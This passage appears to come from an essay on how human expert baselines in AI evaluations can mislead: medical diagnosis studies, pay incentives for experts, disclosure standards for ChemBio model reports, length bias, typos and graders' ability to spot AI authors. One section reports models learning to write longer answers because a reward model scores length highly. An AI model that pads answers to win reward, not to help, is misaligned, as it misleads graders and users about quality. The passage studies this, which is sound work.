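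AMIE's training strengthens the objection. In each round, Google trained AMIE on 11,686 simulated consultations in an online chat. AMIE also served as the critic, giving feedback on qualities such as empathy, professionalism and whether the questions helped to reach the diagnosis. Tu and colleagues later used several of these qualities to compare AMIE with the doctors. AMIE had therefore been trained extensively for almost exactly this test, in a format that was new to the doctors.

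The unfamiliar format probably affected ratings of communication more than ratings of diagnosis, because a doctor who types slowly or tersely could seem less caring while still asking the right questions. But typing takes time, so a doctor may also ask fewer questions and miss the diagnosis. The study can't separate these effects because no doctor saw patients in the usual way.

The results are still useful for a health service that wants to offer consultations by text, since its doctors would face some of the same limits, though they would get more practice. In a later study with several visits per patient, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, AMIE's treatment plans were at least comparable to the doctors' overall. AMIE did better on some measures at the first visit, but the gap closed at later visits. One reason could be that the doctors got used to the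 format, though later visits also involve different decisions.

Researchers have since tried AMIE in a real clinic, with doctors working much as they normally do. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients chatted with AMIE before an urgent care appointment, and their doctors could read a transcript or summary. The doctors completed 60 surveys, but in 16 cases they had not had a chance to read the material. In the other 44, they found it helpful 75% of the time, and 57% of the time they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. These surveys measure whether AMIE helps doctors, not whether it diagnoses better than they do.

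### Doctors without their usual tools

In Microsoft's MAI-DxO system, one language model plays five doctors with different jobs, such as keeping a list of likely diagnoses or looking for evidence against the leading one. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The human or AI making the diagnosis starts with a few sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model has the full case file and reveals each finding only when asked for it.

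The human baseline was a panel of 21 doctors from the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They used the same kind of text interface as the models and worked on the 56 most recent cases, completing an average of 36 each. They had no time limit and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests per case |
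|---|---|---|
| Doctors, average | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| Doctors, best individual | 41% | not given |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, low-cost version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The AI scores cover all 304 cases, while the doctors' scores cover only the 56 recent ones. This mismatch probably didn't exaggerate the gap between them, because the AI systems tended to do slightly better on the recent cases. Most of those cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorisation is also unlikely to explain the result.

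A stronger objection is that Nori and colleagues told the doctors not to consult search engines, language models or any other outside source. In practice, a doctor with a puzzling patient can look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. MAI-DxO couldn't ask colleagues either, but language models are trained on a great deal of medical literature, while the doctors had to rely on what they could remember across all of medicine.

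Nori and colleagues give two reasons for barring the doctors from using search engines. The cases are online, so a doctor could have found the answer by searching for the symptoms. Some search engines also now show AI-written summaries, and the researchers wanted to measure the doctors' own ability, not the quality of their AI tools. They chose generalists because the cases cover so many fields, and they describe the human results as a "first-order approximation". They also ask whether the AI system should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital team of generalists and specialists.

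The risk that doctors would find the published answer is a good reason to ban open web searches, but not to remove every reference. Researchers could have supplied textbooks and clinical guidelines offline, or used unpublished cases. Reference tools might not have closed MAI-DxO's lead of about 60 points, but no group of doctors had them, so nobody can tell how much they would have helped.

o3 scored 78.6% with a simple prompt and no simulated panel, so Microsoft's decision to compare one doctor with a simulated panel of five matters less than it might seem. The panel mostly made the diagnoses cheaper. The doctors produced 764 diagnoses for the 56 cases, nearly 14 per case, so researchers could also calculate a human consensus from the data. That consensus would be a closer match for the version of MAI-DxO that combines several simulated panels.

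The choice of human score also changes how impressive the result sounds. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes MAI-DxO's accuracy as "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". That compares its best version with the average doctor. It was about twice as accurate as the best doctor. The best doctor's score of 41% was probably not just luck, because if all 21 doctors were equally good and each did 36 cases, the top score would typically be about 32%.

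The cases were also unusual, because the journal selects them for being difficult and instructive. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease that wasn't there. The test also gave doctors no credit for recognising when nothing serious is wrong, which a cautious primary care doctor is good at.

The doctors also worked from written findings, even for scans. When a test includes the images themselves, the setting can put experts at a different disadvantage. Radiologists normally use a dedicated workstation where they can adjust the contrast, scroll through a whole scan and compare it with earlier ones. If a test shows them a single picture in a web browser, they may perform quite differently from how they do at work.

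### How pay can lower the human score

Even experts with enough time and the right tools may not try their hardest on every question. At the UK's AI Security Institute, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen paid people a base rate for each answer and a bonus for each correct one. When a question looked too hard, some people entered a brief wrong answer and moved on.

Suppose experts earn $5 for each answer and another $10 if it is correct, and half an hour of work on a hard question gives them a 20% chance of getting it right. That work adds only $2 to their pay on average, while a careless answer earns $5 in a minute. An expert who wants to maximise their pay will therefore give a careless answer.

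When experts skip the hardest questions or put little effort into them, the human score falls on the questions that often matter most when a model is close to expert level. If the experts skip a quarter of the questions and would have got 20% of those right, the baseline falls by five percentage points, and a model could then beat the experts without improving. The final scores don't reveal the problem, because a short wrong answer written with little effort looks much like a real attempt that failed.

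Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen say it helps to work with people they have known for a long time. Before a large study, they also ask colleagues to look for ways to get paid without doing the work. Researchers can also check how long people spent on each question, since a series of one-minute answers to questions that should take half an hour would be a clear warning.

Hourly pay removes the reason to skip questions. Zhang and colleagues paid the novices on the written tests $28 an hour with no bonus for good results, which they argue gave people little reason to cheat by using a model when they weren't supposed to. But the novices also had little financial reason, beyond the hourly pay, to keep working on a hard question.

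Instructions can have a similar effect to pay. Nori and colleagues set no time limit but asked their doctors to complete as many cases as possible during the study. A doctor who took that request seriously would have moved on from a difficult case sooner. The average of 11.8 minutes may partly reflect this, although the study has no slower group for comparison.

To illustrate good reporting, McCaslin and colleagues describe an invented panel that combines hourly pay with a bonus. The experts earn $200 an hour, plus $50 to $200 if their overall score passes certain thresholds. Because the bonus depends on the whole test and the hourly pay continues, experts gain little by rushing through a hard question. But an expert who expects to miss the lowest threshold has no financial reason to try harder.

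### What developers disclose about their experts

Readers can judge these problems only if developers describe the human baseline. McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard, published in August 2025, has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests. Its criteria for human baselines cover who took part, how they scored and what conditions they worked under. A report can satisfy a criterion fully, partially or not at all.

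For partial credit, a report must give the number of people and their qualifications, suitable summary scores, the time limit and the resources people could use. For full credit, it must also explain how the developer recruited and motivated them, how long they spent on a typical question and how uncertain the scores are. It must disclose any important differences between the human and AI versions of the test, and justify the choice of summary score. All of this must appear in the model report itself, even if another organisation collected the human answers and published the details elsewhere.

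A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another way to interpret the score. McCaslin and colleagues accept reasons such as cost, legal limits or models already being far ahead of experts.

The o1 card came out before the standard existed, but it shows how much can be missing:

| Information | ProtocolQA | Tacit-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| Number of experts | 19 | not given |
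| Qualifications | PhD and over a year of laboratory work | not given |
| Recruitment | not given | not given |
| Scores | median and consensus | median and consensus |
| Uncertainty | not given | not given |
| Time and resources | not given | not given |
| Pay or other motivation | not given | not given |

For *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, three analysts applied STREAM to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in spring 2025, before the standard came out. For each test, they counted how many of the applicable criteria the report met at least partially. These counts cover all aspects of testing, including human baselines. On their best-documented tests, OpenAI's o3 report met 11 of 20 criteria, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met 5 of 19. The analysts chose these reports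 because they were among the most detailed available, so the average report was probably worse.

The companies also differed in whether they reported human scores. The OpenAI and Anthropic reports included expert scores for the VCT, but the Gemini report compared its model only with earlier Gemini models. When the analysts added published expert scores for six tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three and plausibly within the margin of error on the others. Readers of the original report could see that the model had improved, but not that it had reached expert level on several tests. The analysts noted that the added VCT comparison was flawed because the experts had taken a stricter version of the test than Gemini had.

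The analysts had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and they recommended repeating their analysis with new models. Their counts stop at spring 2025, so they don't measure how often 2026 reports comply. Individual documents from 2026 still vary in what they disclose. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card gives the size of at least one panel, 12 experts, and the percentile used as a threshold. SecureBio's public summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol tests describes the people in the comparison only as PhD-level or subject-matter experts and refers to a separate technical report for the methods.

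## What a difference in length does

AI models usually write longer answers than the experts they are compared with. In four of the studies below, the models' answers were about two to six times as long. A grader who prefers the longer answer may value its extra content or take length as a sign of quality, and most study designs can't separate the two.

### Why models write more than experts

Experts need more time to write longer answers. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) studied a drug information centre in Hannover, Germany, where doctors and pharmacists answer other clinicians' questions about medicines. The researchers roughly estimated that an answer took 30 to 120 minutes, but the median answer was only 77 words long. The experts presumably spent most of that time finding and checking the information. ChatGPT wrote a median of 186 words within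 seconds.

The centre's staff were also writing for colleagues, so they had little need to explain basic terms or reassure anyone. Pay can shorten answers too. Experts who earn a set amount per answer, as in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, earn less per hour if they write more, while unpaid forum volunteers have no such reason to be brief.

People can be brief even when a question invites a longer reply. *ProCompNav* (2026) describes an AI system that searches for a particular object and asks its user questions to narrow the search. When 20 people answered in their own words, in Korean, 89.1% of their replies had three words or fewer, while the AI model that simulated users in the study wrote long replies. All 20 people preferred questions with two possible answers.

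Models have often learned to write at length. Developers train them partly on human preferences, using people's choices between pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the developer trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that, in three settings, longer answers accounted for most of the rise in reward during training. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement.

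Those experiments used much older models, but newer chatbots still write a lot. In *Quality and Usability of Prostate Cancer Information Generated by Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot each typically wrote about 660 words of patient information, while Perplexity typically wrote 1,022 and Claude 1,241.

Some of that length is useful. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often rate thorough explanations above vague ones and sometimes ask for more detail. But *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites research in which models used more words than necessary even when told to be concise, and the wordier answers were often less accurate.

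### How length can raise or lower a score

A longer answer has more chances to meet a rubric's criteria. Suppose each 50 words of an answer have a 10% chance of meeting any given criterion. A 50-word answer would then meet 10% of the criteria on average, and a 200-word answer about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴).

In practice the advantage can be much smaller. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to assess work that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced for 30 legal tasks. The researchers had instructed Claude to write at three levels of quality, and the better output in a pair was the longer one 99.3% of the time. The better output won only 54.2% of the time when the lawyers scored outputs with a rubric (counting ties as half), and 66.9% of the time when they chose directly between two outputs.

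The two outputs scored the same on individual rubric criteria in about three quarters of comparisons. But even the shorter outputs were substantial documents, and may already have met most of the criteria that Claude could meet. An expert's 50-word answer could lose far more points under a rubric.

Longer replies can also seem more caring. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* compared doctors' and a chatbot's replies to patients. The chatbot's replies more often encouraged follow-up questions, praised patients for seeking help and acknowledged their feelings, and they seemed less hurried. All of this takes words, so a doctor who writes two sentences will usually leave it out.

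But every extra claim is another chance to make a mistake, and long answers tire graders. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* typically took 1.92 minutes to choose between two outputs, or about six minutes for the three pairs in a set of three outputs. The differences in length that Yang and colleagues report suggest that three outputs together had roughly 4,000 to 5,000 words, which would take 16 to 20 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Many of the lawyers must have skimmed. Fatigue may sometimes help a long answer, because a grader who skims may miss its errors and still give it credit for looking thorough.

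### Doctors and a chatbot on a public forum

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) used 195 questions drawn at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators check their credentials. Each question had a doctor's reply from October 2022. In December 2022 the researchers gave the same questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

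Three health professionals judged each pair of replies. They saw the replies in random order, without labels or revealing phrases. They chose the better one and rated both from 1 to 5 for quality and empathy. The graders were co-authors of the study.

The doctors' replies averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211. The graders preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 judgements. The chatbot's replies averaged 4.13 for quality, against 3.26 for the doctors', and 3.65 for empathy, against 2.15.

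Ayers and colleagues then repeated the comparison using only the longer doctor replies. The figure for the shorter half in this table is calculated from their other results:

| Doctor replies included | Chatbot preferred |
|---|---|
| All | 78.6% |
| Shorter half | about 86% |
| Longer half | 71.4% |
| Longest quarter | 62.0% |

The chatbot stayed ahead even against the longest quarter of the doctors' replies, which is some evidence that length was not the only reason for its lead. But that quarter started at about 62 words, while the middle half of the chatbot's replies ran from 168 to 245. Given the published average and quartiles, the doctors' longest replies can't have averaged more than about 174 words, and probably averaged much less. The analysis therefore reduced the difference in length but didn't remove it.

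The fall from 78.6% to 62.0% doesn't measure the effect of length either, because doctors who chose to write more may have known more about the topic or cared more about the question. Some questions may also need a detailed reply that is harder for a chatbot to give. Doctors who wrote less might not have done as well if they had been asked to write 150 words.

Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that graders may have mistaken length for empathy. In one of their examples, someone had hit their head on a metal bar. The doctor listed the warning signs and said to rush to the emergency room if any appeared in the next 24 hours. The three graders rated the doctor's reply higher on average for quality (4.67 to 4.33), but all of them preferred the chatbot's much longer reply, which they rated higher for empathy (4.67 to 2.33).

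Graders sometimes preferred the shorter reply. For example, two of the three graders preferred a doctor's brief answer about a lingering cough. The doctor suggested a specific medicine and raised the possibility of mild asthma, while the chatbot gave general advice such as drinking fluids and using a humidifier.

Other studies have found similar results. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with a large sample of online participants, who also rated the chatbot higher for quality and empathy. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* combined 13 studies and estimated a 73% chance that people would see ChatGPT as more empathic than a human practitioner. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions from Reddit, and assessors rated their replies higher than the doctors'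 in nine of ten areas.

These studies make it unlikely that the original result was a fluke, but they don't show how much length contributed to it, because they repeated the comparison with the same kind of forum reply.

### Whether the human answers are too short

One way to study the effect of length is to check whether longer answers score higher among the human answers and among the AI answers separately. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 30 members of the public rated replies to real patient messages. Clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters (roughly 45 words) and the AI's averaged 1,471. Average satisfaction was 3.05 out of 5 for the clinicians' replies and 3.96 for the AI's.

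Readers were more satisfied with longer clinician replies, but the length of the AI's replies made no clear difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that very short replies lower satisfaction. That would make sense if a reply needs a certain length to seem adequate but gains little from being longer.

The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between length and satisfaction was 0.23 for clinicians and 0.10 for the AI, and chance could easily explain the difference. Clinicians in internal medicine wrote the shortest replies, at about 146 characters, and the correlation there was close to zero.

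Researchers can also ask readers about length. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated the length of answers to questions about weight-loss surgery from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as ideal. Doctors' answers averaged 2.4 and the model's 3.4. The patients thought the doctors wrote too little and the model slightly too much, so they didn't treat every extra word as an improvement. They also rated the model's answers as much more complete (4.5 to 3.4), which suggests they felt the doctors' shorter answers left out information.

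### Therapists and ChatGPT

*When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with 13 experts, mostly psychologists. The experts knew about the comparison, and each responded to nine of 18 short scenes from couple therapy. They voted for the best human response to each scene, and the researchers voted for ChatGPT's best. Then 830 members of the public read one of the two winning responses to each scene, chosen at random, and rated it on five qualities, such as empathy and suitability for therapy.

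Nobody limited the length of the responses, and ChatGPT's were 1.91 times as long as the therapists'. ChatGPT's responses averaged 27.72 on a scale from 5 to 35, and the therapists' averaged 26.12. Hatch and colleagues call this difference large because they compare it with the small variation in their estimates, but it was only 1.6 points on a 30-point range.

The study's analysis that controls for length is easy to misread because it didn't use the public's ratings. Hatch and colleagues also had a text-classification program score the 36 responses, and they adjusted those scores for the length of each response and for its numbers of nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and pronouns.

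After the adjustment, ChatGPT's lead in empathy fell from 0.75 to 0.25 standard deviations, and its lead in how "connecting" the responses were fell from 1.00 to 0.83. Neither remaining lead was statistically reliable. Its lead in cultural competence rose from 0.81 to 0.97.

With six controls and only 36 responses, these estimates are very imprecise. The 95% interval for empathy runs from −0.73 to 1.18, so it includes a large advantage for either ChatGPT or the therapists. The controls also overlap, because a longer response nearly always has more nouns and verbs, so even a precise result would not have separated the effect of length from that of word choice. It would also have described only the program's scores, so this study can't show how much length affected the 830 readers.

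### Studies that limit or match length

A limit on the model's answers avoids some of these statistical problems. Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, used 200 questions about cancer from the same Reddit forum. They told three chatbots to keep to 125 words, the average length of the doctors' replies. Six specialists in cancer and palliative care rated the replies from 1 to 5, with three ratings for each:

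| | Average words | Quality | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 125 | 3.00 | 2.43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 136 | 3.25 | 3.17 |
| GPT-4 | 140 | 3.52 | 3.28 |
| Claude | 198 | 3.56 | 3.62 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stayed roughly within the length limit and still scored higher than the doctors, so the chatbots' lead doesn't depend on replies several times as long. Claude exceeded the limit, and its replies averaged 58 words longer than GPT-4's. They scored clearly higher for empathy but almost the same for quality. Extra words may raise empathy scores more easily than quality scores, although the two models also differ in other ways.

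GPT-3.5's lead was much smaller than in the study by Ayers and colleagues. It was 0.25 points instead of 0.87 for quality, and 0.74 instead of 1.50 for empathy. The limit may explain part of this, but the questions, doctors and graders also differed.

Matching the average length also doesn't make the replies to each question equally long. The uncertainty that Chen and colleagues report implies a standard deviation of at least 80 words for the doctors' replies and about 10 for GPT-4's. Many doctors must have written far fewer than 125 words, and the chatbots' replies to those questions were still much longer.

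Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) matched lengths more closely in *Putting ChatGPT’s Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*. For each of ten patient questions, they asked ChatGPT for a reply with roughly as many words as the human's. They studied whether patients could tell the replies apart and trusted them, so the study doesn't settle which replies patients would prefer at equal length.

Researchers can also match answers by length without changing them. For each question in its human evaluation, *RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand research papers, used the three model answers that were closest in length. This works when there are many answers to choose from, but if every expert writes about 50 words and every model about 200, there are no close matches.

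A length limit also changes what the study measures, from how well the model normally answers to how well it answers under the limit, which may be better or worse. A model limited to 125 words must decide what to leave out, which is a skill in itself, and its users may never see answers that short.

### Experiments that change the length

To isolate the effect of length, researchers would need to give readers short and long versions of the same answer. Yang and colleagues came close in a follow-up to their main study. They left each high-quality legal output unchanged and had Claude rewrite the weaker one, which had been shorter, to be longer by the same amount. If the better output had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new target was 2,000.

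Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 choices between the outputs in these new pairs. They had preferred the better output 70.3% of the time in the original pairs, but making the weaker output longer reduced this to 43.7%, so they probably now favored the weaker one.

Yang and colleagues used a simple model to estimate how much of the original lead came from length. It assumes that being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changed:

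Before = 50 + Q + L = 70.3

After = 50 + Q − L = 43.7

L is the contribution of length and Q that of everything else, both in percentage points. Solving the equations gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two thirds of the original 20.3-point lead was associated with length. At equal length, the better output would win 57% of the time. The 95% interval for Q runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points, so the size of the remaining lead is very uncertain.

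This doesn't prove that two thirds of the lead was bias, because Claude may have added useful analysis when it wrote more. If so, the lawyers had good reason to change their minds. The size of the length difference also mattered less than expected. In the original pairs, the better output won 64.0% of the time when the two were closest in length and 65.7% when they were furthest apart. The lawyers may have noticed which output was longer but paid little attention to how much longer it was.

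Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, kept the answer the same and changed only the explanation. In the relevant experiments, 179 people estimated how likely a model's answers were to be right. Some responses had a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some had a short one (24 to 34 words), and some gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

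Longer explanations made people more confident in answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, people would have been more confident in the right one about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no explanation, and the difference was not reliable.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar effect when people answered questions themselves with a model's help. Explanations made them more likely to follow the model whether it was right or wrong. The explanations in both studies contained reasons, so neither study tested pure padding. The participants were also not expert graders, who might be harder to sway when they already know the answer.

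In *ConCISE* (2025), researchers told GPT-4o to lengthen answers by repeating points and adding filler, while keeping every fact and adding no new ones. They then asked three people which answers were more concise. Asking experts which answers were better would test directly whether padding raises a score. Researchers could also pad the experts' own answers this way, to see how much of a model's lead disappears when those answers are longer but contain nothing new.

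### When readers prefer the shorter answer

*PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared models in several languages, found that human graders slightly preferred the longer answer, a little more than automated graders did. The preference grew with the difference in length but weakened once the difference passed 100 words. The researchers suspected that the longest answers contained gibberish, because the models were weak in some of the languages.

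Krichevsky and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to 70 real questions with much shorter answers from doctors at the Hannover drug information centre. Three graders with medical training preferred the doctors' answers in 97% to 100% of cases. Ayers and colleagues got the opposite result, although both studies used GPT-3.5 and in both the chatbot wrote far more than the doctors.

The human answers in Hannover were probably much better than those on Reddit. A senior doctor checked every Hannover answer before it went out, while the Reddit doctors were volunteers replying to strangers. The Hannover questions were harder and came mostly from other doctors. They were also in German, which may have put ChatGPT at a disadvantage. The graders counted leaving out irrelevant or redundant information as part of quality, so padding could lower the score.

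The graders recognised ChatGPT's answers almost every time, and Krichevsky and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the grading. Some of the doctors' lead could therefore reflect distrust of AI.

The longer answers also contained more errors. The most experienced grader found factual errors in 17.1% of the doctors' answers and 55.7% of ChatGPT's answers, which were about 2.4 times as long. If both had made errors at the same rate per word, about 36% of ChatGPT's answers would have contained one (1 − 0.829²·⁴). Length could explain some of the extra errors, but ChatGPT also made more errors per word.

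## What typos and other signs of the author do

A typo in an expert's answer can change the measured gap between the expert and the model in two ways. It can lower the grader's opinion of the content even when the meaning is clear, which favours the model. It can also suggest that a person wrote the answer, which breaks the blinding and can favour either side, depending on what the graders think of AI.

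### How much spelling and grammar errors cost

Education researchers have studied for decades whether spelling errors affect the marks teachers give an essay for its content. Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011), in *It Is More Than Just the Message*, combined experiments in which markers scored the same essay with and without errors. Spelling errors lowered the score by 0.38 standard deviations on average, and grammar errors by 0.56. A median essay would fall to about the 35th percentile with spelling errors and the 29th with grammar errors.

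Each of these averages comes from only five results. The markers were teachers, trainee teachers and college instructors, and in most of the experiments the researchers told them to score the content. Ordinary rubric training did not remove such effects. In one experiment, an effect disappeared after markers had studied the research on these biases and learned to keep a mental count of the errors they noticed.

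The essays contained a lot of errors. Where the rate is known, 3% to 13% of the words were misspelled, and even 3% means nine misspellings in a 300-word answer. Nobody tested a rate of about 1%, which might be typical of a careful expert. Most of the essays also came from schools. In the one spelling experiment with a college text, misspelling 13% of the words made almost no difference, and in the one grammar experiment with college texts the penalty was only 0.24. On the other hand, experts on a panel nearly always type, and markers scored typed essays 0.48 standard deviations lower than the same essays in handwriting, possibly because they expect typed text to be polished.

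Lay readers penalise typos too. In *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties* (Witchel, Jones and colleagues, 2022), 100 people rated the trustworthiness of short texts about multiple sclerosis from 0 to 100. Two typos lowered the rating by 5.9 points and five typos by 13.5, or about three points each. Five typos had nearly half the effect of the largest difference in content, which was 28.6 points. An earlier experiment, *Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive Penalties to Trustworthiness* (Witchel, Thompson and colleagues, 2020), found that the penalties for typos and for words in capitals add together.

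To maximize the effect of the typos, the researchers chose a topic that most participants would not know. When they asked another 30 people how they had made their ratings, nearly half mentioned spelling or grammar and only 20% mentioned what they already knew. Specialists can check the content directly, so they need such clues less.

Professionals can still judge typos harshly when they have little else to go on. In *Costly mistakes* (Sterkens, Caers and colleagues, 2023), 445 recruiters assessed invented résumés. Two spelling errors lowered the chance of an interview by 7.3 percentage points, and five errors lowered it by 18.5 points. About half of the penalty came from the recruiters' impression that the applicants were less intelligent, less careful or worse with people. Recruiters have some reason to think this way, since they are judging a person. A grader deciding whether a laboratory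 procedure would work has much less reason to, but may form the same impression.

*Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing* (Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali, 2020) reports the experiment closest to an expert panel. Scholars rated the scientific quality of four research abstracts, some of which had unusual grammar but the same content. The odds of a higher rating were about a quarter as large for the abstracts with unusual grammar. That estimate is very imprecise, with uncertainty ranging from almost no effect to a reduction of more than 90% in the odds. Only 53 people rated any abstracts, a survey error meant that two of the four never appeared with unusual grammar, and the effect was no longer statistically significant in several other analyses. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues call their results inconclusive.

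### Language errors against factual errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested whether graders penalize factual errors more than typos. They used 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a correct answer of about 100 words, a correct answer half as long, and versions with spelling errors, grammar errors or false statements. Graders compared the answers in pairs and either chose one or called a tie.

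Wu and Aji reported Elo ratings, which chess players use to rank one another. The difference between two ratings gives the score that one side should expect against the other:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

The next table gives the win rate this formula predicts for the full-length correct answer against each flawed one, counting a tie as half a win. A rate of 50% would mean the flaw made no difference.

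| Flaw in the other answer | Crowd workers | Annotators with master's degrees | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors | 57% | 53% | 82% |
| Grammar errors | 61% | 58% | 98% |
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% | 60% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| No errors, but half the length | 67% | 68% | 90% |

The crowd workers penalized bad grammar about as much as several major factual errors, which included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. The annotators with master's degrees penalized the factual errors far more. Wu and Aji call these annotators experts, but the annotators were experts in English at most, and the questions needed no specialist knowledge. They also made only 200 comparisons, or about 33 for each version, so differences of a few points in their column mean little.

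The grammar errors were much worse than anything a native speaker would type by accident. One answer advises the reader to "get with plenty sleep". But the annotators with master's degrees mostly disregarded them, which suggests that a few typos would barely lower a careful grader's rating of an expert's answer. GPT-4 marked answers down heavily for the same errors, but it is now a very old model.

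Wu and Aji also asked graders to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language, but this did not fully solve the problem. The annotators with master's degrees still rated the ungrammatical answers as less accurate than the grammatical ones, although neither contained a factual error. By the same formula, the grammatical answer would score about 65% on accuracy. OpenAI also asked its evaluators about accuracy separately in the o1 comparison, but the quality of the writing may still have affected their judgement.

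### Faults on the surface of a model's work

Models rarely misspell words, but their work can have other visible faults. In GDPval, where models had to produce finished documents, more than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had what Patwardhan and colleagues call egregious formatting errors. GPT-5 lost to the professionals mainly because of formatting, whereas Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed the instructions.

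OpenAI then wrote a longer prompt that told GPT-5 to check its own work. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points.

Bad formatting may not account for those five points, because OpenAI made several other changes at the same time, any of which could have raised the win rate without improving the formatting. The prompt also told GPT-5 to check its work against each instruction, avoid unnecessary words and make sure every file opened properly. GPT-5 looked at images of its own pages 97% of the time, up from 15%, so it could also have noticed a missing chart or a wrong total. OpenAI let the model download material from the internet, and had it produce four versions of its work, from which a second copy of GPT-5 picked the best.

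The effect of formatting could also be larger than five points, because most of the PowerPoint files still had serious errors. To isolate the effect, OpenAI would have had to give graders both the original files and copies with only the black squares removed.

A grader who had seen the black squares in several files would soon have guessed that an AI model had produced those files. The new prompt may therefore have made GPT-5's work both better-looking and harder to recognise.

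### How well graders guess the author

GDPval's graders may also have recognised some models by features of their writing, such as em dashes. The effect of these clues depends first on whether graders can tell an AI's work from a person's.

Most people can't tell AI writing from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which 4,600 participants tried to recognise AI-written self-descriptions. They were right 50% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing, and in another study training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Practice with AI seems to help much more. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), readers judged sets of 60 articles, half of them by AI. Ordinary readers did about as well as chance, while five people who often used ChatGPT for writing were highly accurate.

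Experts in a subject cannot always tell AI work from human work. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of studies that test this, includes spine surgeons who could not tell which personal statements an AI had written and psychologists who could not recognise AI-written advice on mental health. University lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. In *The Perfection Paradox* (2026), 16 software experts looked at designs for an API, the set of commands through which one program uses another. Only three recognised the AI's design, fewer than expected by chance. Many of the others took its consistency as a sign of an experienced human designer. A wrong guess also breaks the blinding, because the grader still judges the work with a particular author in mind.

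Other panels have been better at identifying the source of an answer. The graders in the Hannover drug information study nearly always recognised ChatGPT's answers, and in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both users and therapists identified the source at rates well above chance.

Judges can often tell AI text from human text even after typos are corrected. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) compared one-page research plans by eight young physicists and astronomers with 24 plans by AI models from 2025. Every plan used the same template and layout, and ChatGPT corrected the typos and grammar in the human ones. Four senior researchers still recognised 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. The best of the four was right 88% of the time and the worst 59%.

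The reviewers said AI plans looked "too clean", had no citations and gave timelines in round numbers. They recognised human plans by references to particular papers, a modest scope and private jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs". Many of these clues are part of the content, so a researcher who removed the citations and realistic timelines to hide the author would also remove some of what made the human plans good.

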